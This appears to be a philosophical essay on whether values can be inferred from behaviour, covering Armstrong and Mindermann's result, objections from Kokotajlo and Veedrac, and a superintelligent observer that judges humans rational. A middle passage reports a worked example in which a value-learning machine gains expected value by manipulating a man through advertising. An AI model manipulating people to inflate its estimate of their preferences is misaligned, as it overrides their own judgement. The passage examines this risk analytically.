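They first argue that human biases are more complicated than they seem. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, a bias called anchoring. A sensible pair would have to specify the exact strength of this bias in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the man never makes a mistake in the indifferent and greedy pairs, and he loses one unit of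 reward with every choice in the negated greedy pair.

They also argue that a sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. People's accounts of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions. A description of the man's errors would therefore also reflect the culture and history of whoever wrote it.

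*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post by Armstrong, states this more briefly. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than his full policy, so an observer must get the rest from another source. For example, we explained the scrolling of the man at his desk by a temptation of 1 and a preference for work of 0.6, but a temptation of 0.9 and a preference of 0.1 would explain it equally well. If 1,024 such combinations fitted and were equally short, picking one would take 10 more bits of information.

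Finally, philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer people's wants and errors from their behaviour. Economists have a simple method, revealed preference, but it treats every failure as something the person chose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this history is suggestive but not proof.

### Could the sensible pair be the shortest?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that these arguments leave open a possibility in which Occam's razor works. Suppose the shortest way to produce the man's policy is to apply the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs would still be only slightly longer, as the proofs require, but they would be longer because each contains the sensible pair. For example, the indifferent planner outputs the man's policy, and the shortest description of that policy is the sensible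 planner and reward function. If the sensible pair takes 1,000,000 bits, the pair with the indifferent planner might take 1,000,200, and an observer who prefers shorter descriptions would choose correctly.

Kokotajlo replied to each of the informal arguments. Human behaviour comes from a large and messy brain, so even its shortest description will be long, and the length of the sensible pair alone doesn't show that a shorter one exists. A description that contains more information also isn't necessarily longer. The walker's destination and the shortest-route rule gave a shorter description than the log of her moves, even though the log didn't include her destination. As for past failures, physicists have worked for centuries without finding a complete theory, and few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to physics.

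He also thought the argument would prove too much, because it applies to physics as well. A physicist explains events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as the observer combines a planner with a reward function, and physics has degenerate explanations too. In one, the universe started as an empty void under the single law that everything that has happened would happen. In another, the initial conditions are the complete history of the universe and the laws do nothing. Both are easy to build from the correct theory, so they are only slightly longer than it. But they give bad answers about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, the empty-void theory implies that nothing would have changed if someone had posted missile launch codes online, because its law produces the same events whatever the starting point.

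### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances. That is like working out the man's policy, and a preference for simplicity may well help with it. Splitting the policy into what he wants and how rationally he pursues it is a further step. With unlimited data and reasoning power, a physicist would have nothing left to do, but someone who wanted to help the man would still have to decide what he wants.

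This answers the comparison with physics well. Kokotajlo's list of events covers only what happened, whereas the policy also covers situations that never arise. For a fair comparison, the physicist would need a complete table of what would follow from any starting conditions. She could then look up the launch codes without knowing the laws of physics, but the observer still couldn't find what the man wants in a complete table of what he does.

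In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why the choice between theories with identical predictions matters more for a person's wants than for physics. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer could use either to launch a satellite, so the choice hardly matters. Two accounts of a person's wants may also make identical predictions, but a machine that tried to satisfy those wants would act very differently depending on which account it used. A commenter on the post gives the example of a coffee drinker whose behaviour two accounts can predict perfectly, although one treats his drinking coffee as a mistake and the other treats his *not* taking heroin as a mistake, since he would want more heroin once he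 had tried it.

The angel example shows why a wrong choice would be harmful, but not that preferring simplicity leads to one. Occam's razor favours general relativity because the angel theory contains all of Einstein's equations and adds the angels. If Kokotajlo is right about the shortest description of the man, Occam's razor would favour the sensible pair over the indifferent one for the same reason.

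An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how harmful the wrong account of people's behaviour could be when a machine can also change that behaviour. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes a man buy something. We could predict the purchase by saying either that he is rational throughout and wants the product once he has seen the advertisement, or that he never wanted it and the advertisement overrode his judgement.

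A machine might have an incentive to manipulate him even if it thought the first account very unlikely. Suppose he can get at most 10 units of what he originally wants, but manipulation would make him so easy to please that he could get 1,000 units of his new want and still get 9 units of the original. If the machine gives a 1% probability to the first account, on which the new want is genuine, manipulating him has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9, or about 18.9, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

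Armstrong defended the conjecture itself by comparing the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, unrelated one, the second file must be longer. He argued that the sensible pair likewise unpacks into the man's policy plus a detailed account of his biases. Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong was assuming what he needed to show, that the biases are unrelated to the shortest description of the policy. Armstrong accepted that a short rule might derive the biases from the policy, but nobody has found one, and he took that as evidence that none exists.

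That evidence is weak, because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy or its shortest description. Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains open. But his alternative requires the shortest description of a human being to consist of one reward function and one planner, divided where we would divide them. There is no reason evolution would have produced a brain like that, and the shortest description might have no part that corresponds to a reward function.

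Kokotajlo shares this doubt, and suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient after all. He expects a better science of the mind to describe people using many components, leaving us to argue about which ones a machine should serve and which it should correct. The shortest description of the man at lunch might include a craving for sugar, a habit of queuing at the cake counter and a plan to lose weight. A preference for simplicity could help us discover all three, but not whether the craving is one of his wants or an obstacle to them. This is a better reason to accept Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion than the degenerate pairs are, because it would hold even if the sensible description were the shortest.

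Simplicity can still help us choose between explanations of what someone wants when one requires more excuses for his behaviour than another. Kokotajlo describes a person who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and doesn't check whether it does any good. We could suppose that he cares about the poor and add a separate excuse for each of these facts. Or we could suppose that he wants people, himself included, to believe that he cares, which explains all three. Most of us would find the shorter explanation more convincing.

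### Looking inside the head

A policy doesn't describe how the person reaches his decisions, so an observer might learn more by examining his brain. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites here.

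If we could read the program Alice follows, we might be able to tell which is true. A program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50% suggests she wants money, while one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are *below* 50% suggests she wants Bob.

But this works only if we know that one quantity in the program represents her chance of winning and another represents Bob's behaviour. We might learn this from the names a programmer gave them, but neurons have no such labels. In a short talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences combine to produce an action. With the labels removed, he could swap knowledge and preferences and the diagram would fit equally well. He accepted that knowing the structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but thought it still leaves far too many.

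In the discussion afterwards, Daniel Filan suggested a richer notion of preference, on which people are more inclined to choose what they prefer. This would exclude the negated pairs, in which a higher reward for scrolling makes the man less likely to scroll. Armstrong agreed that we need something richer. But he argued to Kokotajlo that although it takes only about two bits to exclude the degenerate pairs, other pairs almost as bad will take their place. By the time the observer has excluded all of those, he said, she will in effect have described the sensible pair by hand.

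### Asking people what they want

Asking the man whether he wishes he had worked doesn't by itself show how to split his policy, because answering is also something he does, and so his answer is already part of the policy. If he says yes, the indifferent planner has one more entry, "say yes when asked", and the greedy reward function gives him 1 for saying it. To treat his answer as evidence of a mistake, the observer has to assume that he knows what he wants and is telling the truth.

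Engineers who train machines on people's judgements have to make a similar assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a drawback of learning from demonstrations, and presents feedback from people as a way to avoid specifying rewards by hand. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that any method that learns from such feedback assumes, openly or not, some model of how people form the preferences they express. They tested whether people can be led to express preferences in a way that fits the chosen model more closely. This could make the model more accurate, but researchers still have to choose it.

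### Where the missing assumptions come from

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. For example, when we say that the man at his desk is giving in to temptation, we assume that people generally care about finishing their work and find phones hard to resist.

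Such assumptions are easy to miss because the people who make them agree with each other. In his talk, Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article she thinks it should have kept. She calls this a bug and fixes it, but it is a bug only in her view of what readers really want. The fix will probably work, since most readers' values are much like hers.

Armstrong hopes that a machine would need only a few assumptions before it could use the large body of psychological research that identifies particular patterns of behaviour as biases. He guesses that the first 2% of the work may be hard and the rest easy. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a more detailed plan. It begins with *partial preferences*, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each linked to the mental model the person was using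 at the time. The method sorts them by level, with preferences about one's own preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down into a single utility function.

Both proposals depend on further normative assumptions. If the man prefers cake to fruit but wishes that he didn't, the method gives the wish priority because of the order in which it combines his preferences, although someone else might think he is being too strict with himself. And psychologists who call a pattern a bias are making a judgement that others may dispute, as Cohen did when he denied that any experiment could show people to be irrational. A machine that treated their research as roughly true would adopt the psychologists' judgement.

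## Would a superintelligent observer be right to judge humans rational?

A machine could lack these normative assumptions and still know almost everything else about people. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds, Wikipedia and social science research. It can perfectly predict human behaviour and manipulate people. He claims that it could still conclude humans are fully rational, and that "it would not be wrong".

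A superintelligent observer might not notice people's mistakes, even if it can predict when they will complain about them. It would know to the second when a man at his desk will put down his phone and complain that he has wasted the morning, but it could know this without agreeing that he has wasted it.

### The preference stance

Dennett's observer treats a system as a rational agent to predict what it will do. Armstrong describes a more general *preference stance*, in which the observer treats something as having preferences but doesn't assume that it pursues them well. Its purpose is to find out what people want so that someone can provide it, and an account that predicts behaviour well may be no use for this.

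Armstrong thinks people find two versions of this stance easy. One is to assume that the other person is rational, as economists often do. The other is empathy, which means treating the other person as someone like oneself. When people applied empathy to the weather, they came to believe in gods, but it predicts other people quite well. Armstrong suggests this is because our goals, our ideas about our goals and our expectations of how people with such goals behave evolved together, so working out what a friend wants also makes us better at predicting her.

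He considers this a fact about us, not about the friend. "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of thunder to anyone who knows what anger is, but a full description of an angry mind would be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about judging other people's irrationality. They compare it to social skills, which feel easy but are very hard to program (an example of *Moravec's paradox*).

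The argument about the superintelligent observer then has five steps:

1. To say that someone has certain preferences is to interpret him, not to report a fact about the world.
2. People interpret one another with empathy, which is complex machinery that feels simple because they already have it.
3. For an observer without this machinery, it is simpler to assume that people are rational.
4. Such an observer could still predict everything people do.
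5. It could therefore predict people perfectly, judge them fully rational and not be wrong.

The third step gives the observer a reason to reach its verdict, but only the first implies that the verdict wouldn't be wrong. If a person's preferences were facts about the world, an observer could get them wrong no matter how simple its account was.

### Veedrac's objection

Armstrong wrote the post in reply to a comment by a reader, Veedrac, on his earlier post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. Veedrac accepted that a planner-reward pair and its negated version are about equally simple, but doubted that we can infer anything about physical people from this. In Veedrac's view, someone who competently pursues good outcomes might still be much simpler than someone who pursues bad outcomes so incompetently that good ones result.

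Veedrac compared this to a mountain and its height map. A program that finds low points on the map is about as simple as one that finds high points on the same map with every height negated. But a physical system that goes down a real mountain, such as a rolling ball, can be much simpler than one that climbs an upside-down copy of it.

Another of Veedrac's examples is a chess program that picks the move with the highest score. If we negate all the scores and have the program pick the lowest, it becomes "anti-rational". If we then run the new program on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the same wires carry the same signals as before, so the rational and anti-rational programs differ only in how we describe the machine.

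Although this seems to support Armstrong, Veedrac argued that if reward functions are part of our descriptions, our failure to find a unique one doesn't show that preferences aren't real. We can also number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and neither numbering is much simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac said, anyone who denied that he preferred a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony would be factually wrong.

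In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong said a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that we have preferences in a subjective sense, which we can partly define through empathy and reflection. Veedrac then asked whether this would still hold for an observer that fully understood conscious experience.

In the temperature example, we can tell which end of the scale is hot because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. If feelings were similarly connected to behaviour, an observer that understood them could rule out the view that we hate everything we do. Another reader suggested that we might be avoiding misery by accident, while trying to avoid its opposite. But Veedrac had already pointed out that coincidence alone is unlikely to explain such a good match between what feels bad and what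 people avoid.

The man at his desk enjoys scrolling at ten o'clock and feels bad about it at noon. Even an observer that knew exactly what everything feels like would have to decide which of those feelings shows what he wants. Veedrac's objection is a good reason to doubt the first step of the argument, since some preferences may be facts about the world, but it doesn't show that the observer would find the man irrational.

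### Has the complexity gone anywhere?

The rule "take the highest reward" is very short, but the observer can't predict anything with it until they add a reward function. A function that predicts a real person perfectly has to contain that person's whole policy. Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes 1,000,000 bits, each short rule takes 50 bits, and turning the policy into a planner or a reward function takes another 50.

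| The observer's conclusion | Planner | Reward function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is fully rational | 50 | 1,000,050 | 1,000,100 |
| He wants nothing | 1,000,050 | 50 | 1,000,100 |
| He always does what he likes least | 50 | 1,000,050 | 1,000,100 |

Calling him rational moves the complexity from the planner to the reward function without reducing the total. All three accounts are 100 bits longer than the policy alone, and none predicts anything the policy doesn't.

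An economist might describe a man as rational and wanting money, leisure and the respect of his colleagues. That description could take a few thousand bits, which might be much shorter than a perfectly accurate account, but it would sometimes predict that he is working when he is actually scrolling. Unless people are far more rational than they seem, the observer can't have an account that is short, treats him as rational and is perfectly accurate.

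Armstrong's third step therefore compares unlike things. The assumption of rationality is simpler than empathy only if we leave out the reward function, whereas empathy includes a great deal of information about what people want and how they behave. Veedrac made the related point that an angry god such as Thor is a bad explanation of thunder until someone sees a giant in the sky throwing spears of lightning, and then it is the only reasonable one. Similarly, people do have human brains, and an observer that predicts them perfectly must already have some equivalent model of how those brains behave, so most of what our empathy contains would add no complexity to that model.

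The observer may lack our way of sorting behaviour into wants and mistakes. That might not take many bits to add, because people's policies include what they would say if asked whether a colleague's scrolling was a mistake. A short instruction could tell the observer to look up their answers. Since these answers vary with people's culture and even with the order of the questions, the instruction would also have to specify whom to ask and how. It might still be short, but a preference for simplicity gives the observer no reason to include it.

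Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy that helps to explain why the observer can always find a rational account. McCarthy compared interpreting a mind to breaking a code. The more enciphered text we have, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both fit. Armstrong's observer has all the text there could be, but this counts against Armstrong only if the key must be much shorter than the text. If the key can be as long as the text, then for any message of the same length, some key will turn the text into that message.

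A reward function with a separate entry for every situation is a key of this kind. The observer can always find one under which a person is rational, so it learns nothing about him by finding one. It can just as easily find one under which he is anti-rational, and by Armstrong's reasoning it would not be wrong about that either.

### Is a stone rational too?

We can use the same method to judge a stone rational. We give it a reward of 1 for lying still when nobody touches it, and 1 for rolling when somebody kicks it. The stone then gets the highest possible reward in every situation. If the observer has no better grounds for judging people rational, it is hard to see what the observer has learned about them.

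Armstrong can accept this result. On his view, we take the preference stance for a purpose, and we have no need to satisfy a stone's preferences. This is consistent, but it means that "fully rational" no longer distinguishes people from stones.

Dennett would exclude the stone, like the lectern, because we chose its desires to fit what we already knew it would do. With people, he says, the intentional stance often lets us predict things that we couldn't predict in any other practical way. If we learn that the man wants to finish a report by Friday, we can predict that he will come in early, skip lunch and be annoyed if the printer breaks, although we have never seen him do any of these things.

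But this goal also makes his scrolling look like a lapse. If we add "and wants to scroll from ten until noon" to remove the lapse, we are choosing his desires to fit what he did, as we did with the stone. For a goal to be informative about a person, it has to be much shorter than a list of everything he does. He will almost certainly fail to act on a goal like that sometimes, so he is less than fully rational when judged by the kind of goal that distinguishes him from a stone.

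### Regret and requests for help

At noon the man says he has wasted the morning scrolling on his phone and asks a colleague to keep it until five. At three he tries to get it back. Most of us would take his regret and his request at noon as good evidence that the scrolling was a mistake.

The observer can assign a reward of 1 to each of these actions, as it could to any answer he gave about what he wants. If he wanted to be without his phone until five, his behaviour at three would make no sense. But the observer assigns rewards to each action in each situation, not to outcomes, so it never has to explain why he worked against himself.

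In another post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong asks how people agree about one another's mistakes. Almost everyone, for example, thinks anchoring is a bias rather than something people value. He suggests that the feeling of regret is one of the main ways we define our own rationality. On his view, however, a rule that counts regret as a sign of error is a normative assumption, which helps define what the person wants rather than revealing wants that were already there.

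Regret isn't a perfect guide, since people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. But an observer that ignores regret is no more neutral, because it assumes that groaning is one more thing the man wanted to do. His behaviour supports this assumption no more than it supports the ordinary view. The reply shows how the observer's verdict can avoid contradiction, but gives no reason to prefer it.

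### Could the verdict be false about what is in the head?

Fodor and Lepore defend *realism*, the view that beliefs and desires are real states of a person. On the version most relevant here, they are inner states that cause what the person does. The rival view, *interpretivism*, is that attributing beliefs and desires always involves some interpretation, and that strictly speaking there are none to discover. Armstrong's first step is a form of interpretivism about preferences.

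If the realist is right, an observer can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about its causes. A wind-up alarm clock and a battery-powered one may ring at the same time every day, but someone who says that the battery-powered one runs on a spring is wrong. Suppose the man's brain contains one state that represents finishing the report as his goal and another process that makes him reach for his phone in spite of it. An observer that says he wanted to scroll all along is wrong about why he did it, even though it predicted that he would.

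Fodor and Lepore give several examples of predicting something without explaining it. Sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States can predict the summer wind without knowing what causes it. We can expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy reliably brings it, and only later wonder what reasons he might have. We can also predict that a certain chess player will fall for a knight fork, a move in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, because he always does. We can do this without knowing what is wrong with his planning or how much of it is rational.

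These examples support Armstrong's fourth step, since an observer could predict people without knowing how rational they are. But they count against moving from "it predicts perfectly" to "it would not be wrong", because the sailors predict the wind correctly even though some of them may have a completely mistaken theory about it.

Armstrong would answer that brain states don't come with labels, so someone has to decide which of them count as wants. Fodor and Lepore reply to arguments of this kind that mountains don't depend on anyone's ability to talk about them, even though it takes some interpretation to say where a mountain ends and a valley begins. Some cases being unclear doesn't show that every case is. They also find it mysterious how a stance could create facts or make them disappear.

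They illustrate this with a fairy tale about a Tree Fairy who protects the soil from Father Erosion. The story may help children remember what forests do, but it adds nothing to ecology, because whether forests have a function doesn't depend on the story. An observer that already knows a man's whole policy is telling the same kind of story when it adds that he wanted to do all of it.

Fodor and Lepore argue only that Dennett's case against realism fails, which doesn't prove that wants are separate inner states. The brain may turn out to have no part that corresponds to a want, and then the realist's objection would no longer hold. But if it has such parts, the observer could be wrong, and Armstrong can't rule this out by pointing to perfect predictions.

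### Dennett's Martians

A powerful enough observer might not treat people as agents at all. Dennett discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that we would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see brokers and buildings as clouds of particles. They can predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without supposing that anybody wants to buy or sell.

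Dennett does not accept that we have beliefs and desires only because less intelligent observers need to treat us as if we did. That would mean we have none from the Martians' point of view. He says we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. The Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers as he orders his 500 shares. But if they don't see that other movements, or another broker, would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

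The example also applies to Armstrong's observer, whose reward function gives the broker a reward of 1 for each finger movement he makes in each situation. The function does not identify all these movements as ways of buying 500 shares. The observer could call the broker fully rational and still miss the same pattern as the Martians, because its verdict only relabels his movements.

To describe the pattern, the observer needs a goal such as "buy 500 shares". Suppose the broker's finger slips and he orders 5,000. Under the first reward function, he wanted to do this, but under the second it is a mistake, which explains why he telephones to cancel. An observer that uses the first function makes no false prediction, because the full policy already includes the call, but it cannot explain why the slip led to the call.

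In Dennett's story, a Martian competes with an Earthling to predict who will arrive at Mrs Gardner's house, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett admits that the story is flawed, because a Martian who enters a contest with someone already treats that person as having beliefs and wanting to win. He concludes that intelligent observers can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, and that they need to take it towards others if they want to learn what those others know. Such observers may still fail to recognise humans as agents, even though they must have the concept of an agent.

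A superintelligent observer that draws conclusions about people would presumably have this idea too. If it ever checks its own calculations, it can distinguish what it was trying to do from what it did. It could make the same distinction for the broker, although it might make it differently than we would.

### Rational compared with what?

In 2020, Armstrong argued that humans are both stunningly rational and stunningly irrational. He assumed a reasonable account of what people want, including wealth, security, happiness and friends. He then set up a scale on which an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent with unlimited rationality scores 1. The fully rational agent could work out cures for diseases from basic physics and become rich and admired. Armstrong guessed that a human might score 1/10¹⁰⁰ or less.

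He then compared people only with random behaviour. Suppose walking to a door takes 20 actions, each with at least two options. A random agent would reach the door at most about once in a million tries, so the walk shows at least 20 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure. A day of walking, eating and talking adds thousands more bits.

These results don't conflict, because one measures how much value people obtain and the other measures how few outcomes would have been at least as good. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes. The best is worth 1,000, the second best is worth 1, and the rest are worth less than 1. Someone who achieves the second best scores 9 bits out of a possible 10, but gets only 0.1% of the best outcome's value.

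The answer also depends on which agents we compare people with. Manheim's *Most Minds are Irrational* starts with someone who would rather have a candy bar than two dollars but would sell it for one. She could keep buying and selling the candy bar at those prices, losing a dollar each time, until her money runs out. With k items, there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) ways to prefer one item in every pair, but only k! of them rank the items consistently.

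| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without cycles | Share without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Most of the possible agents are therefore irrational. But Manheim acknowledges that the result depends on how we define the possibilities. If we had counted only consistent orders, every agent would have been rational. Real people don't choose their preferences at random, so the table doesn't show how likely a person is to have cyclic preferences.

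Chess gives a similar result if we specify the goal in advance. If there are about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns and only one is best, around one in 10⁶⁰ possible players is perfect. Nearly all possible players lose to a perfect opponent, but if we choose their goal afterwards, we could say that they wanted to lose. Likewise, any program that finishes running is rational if its goal is to produce whatever output it produced. Manheim doubts that this is what we mean by rationally pursuing a goal.

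Armstrong's superintelligent observer chooses the goal afterwards in this way. It could even call the candy-bar trader fully rational by assigning her a goal that scores 1 for buying in one situation and 1 for selling in the next. That description fits everything she does, even though she loses all her money.

### In what sense would the observer be right?

The trader satisfies the observer's definition of rationality, which requires only that some reward function gives its highest value to each thing a person does. But her preferences between candy and money are inconsistent, and she trades ineffectively if she wants to keep her money. The definition also doesn't require people's beliefs to fit their evidence. When people call someone rational in everyday English, they normally mean that her preferences are consistent, that she pursues her goals effectively, or that her beliefs fit her evidence.

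The observer can predict exactly when we will call someone irrational, including the trader and the man who gave up his morning to his phone. So if "rational" means what we use it to mean, the observer would know that "humans are fully rational" is false. It could truthfully say only that there is a reward function for which our behaviour is perfect.

Armstrong could reply that our use of the word "rational" depends on human empathy, and that a different kind of mind has no reason to adopt it. That seems right, but then the observer is using the word in a different sense, which applies to every person and every stone, and doesn't disagree with us about anyone's behaviour.

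The argument shows only that the observer would be right in a weak sense, in that nothing people do or would do contradicts its verdict. That is enough if the observer only wants to predict people. But if it wants to help them, it has to choose between accounts that are all right in this sense and recommend different things. Armstrong therefore wants to give machines something like human empathy, so that they divide our behaviour into wants and mistakes as we do. They could predict us without it.
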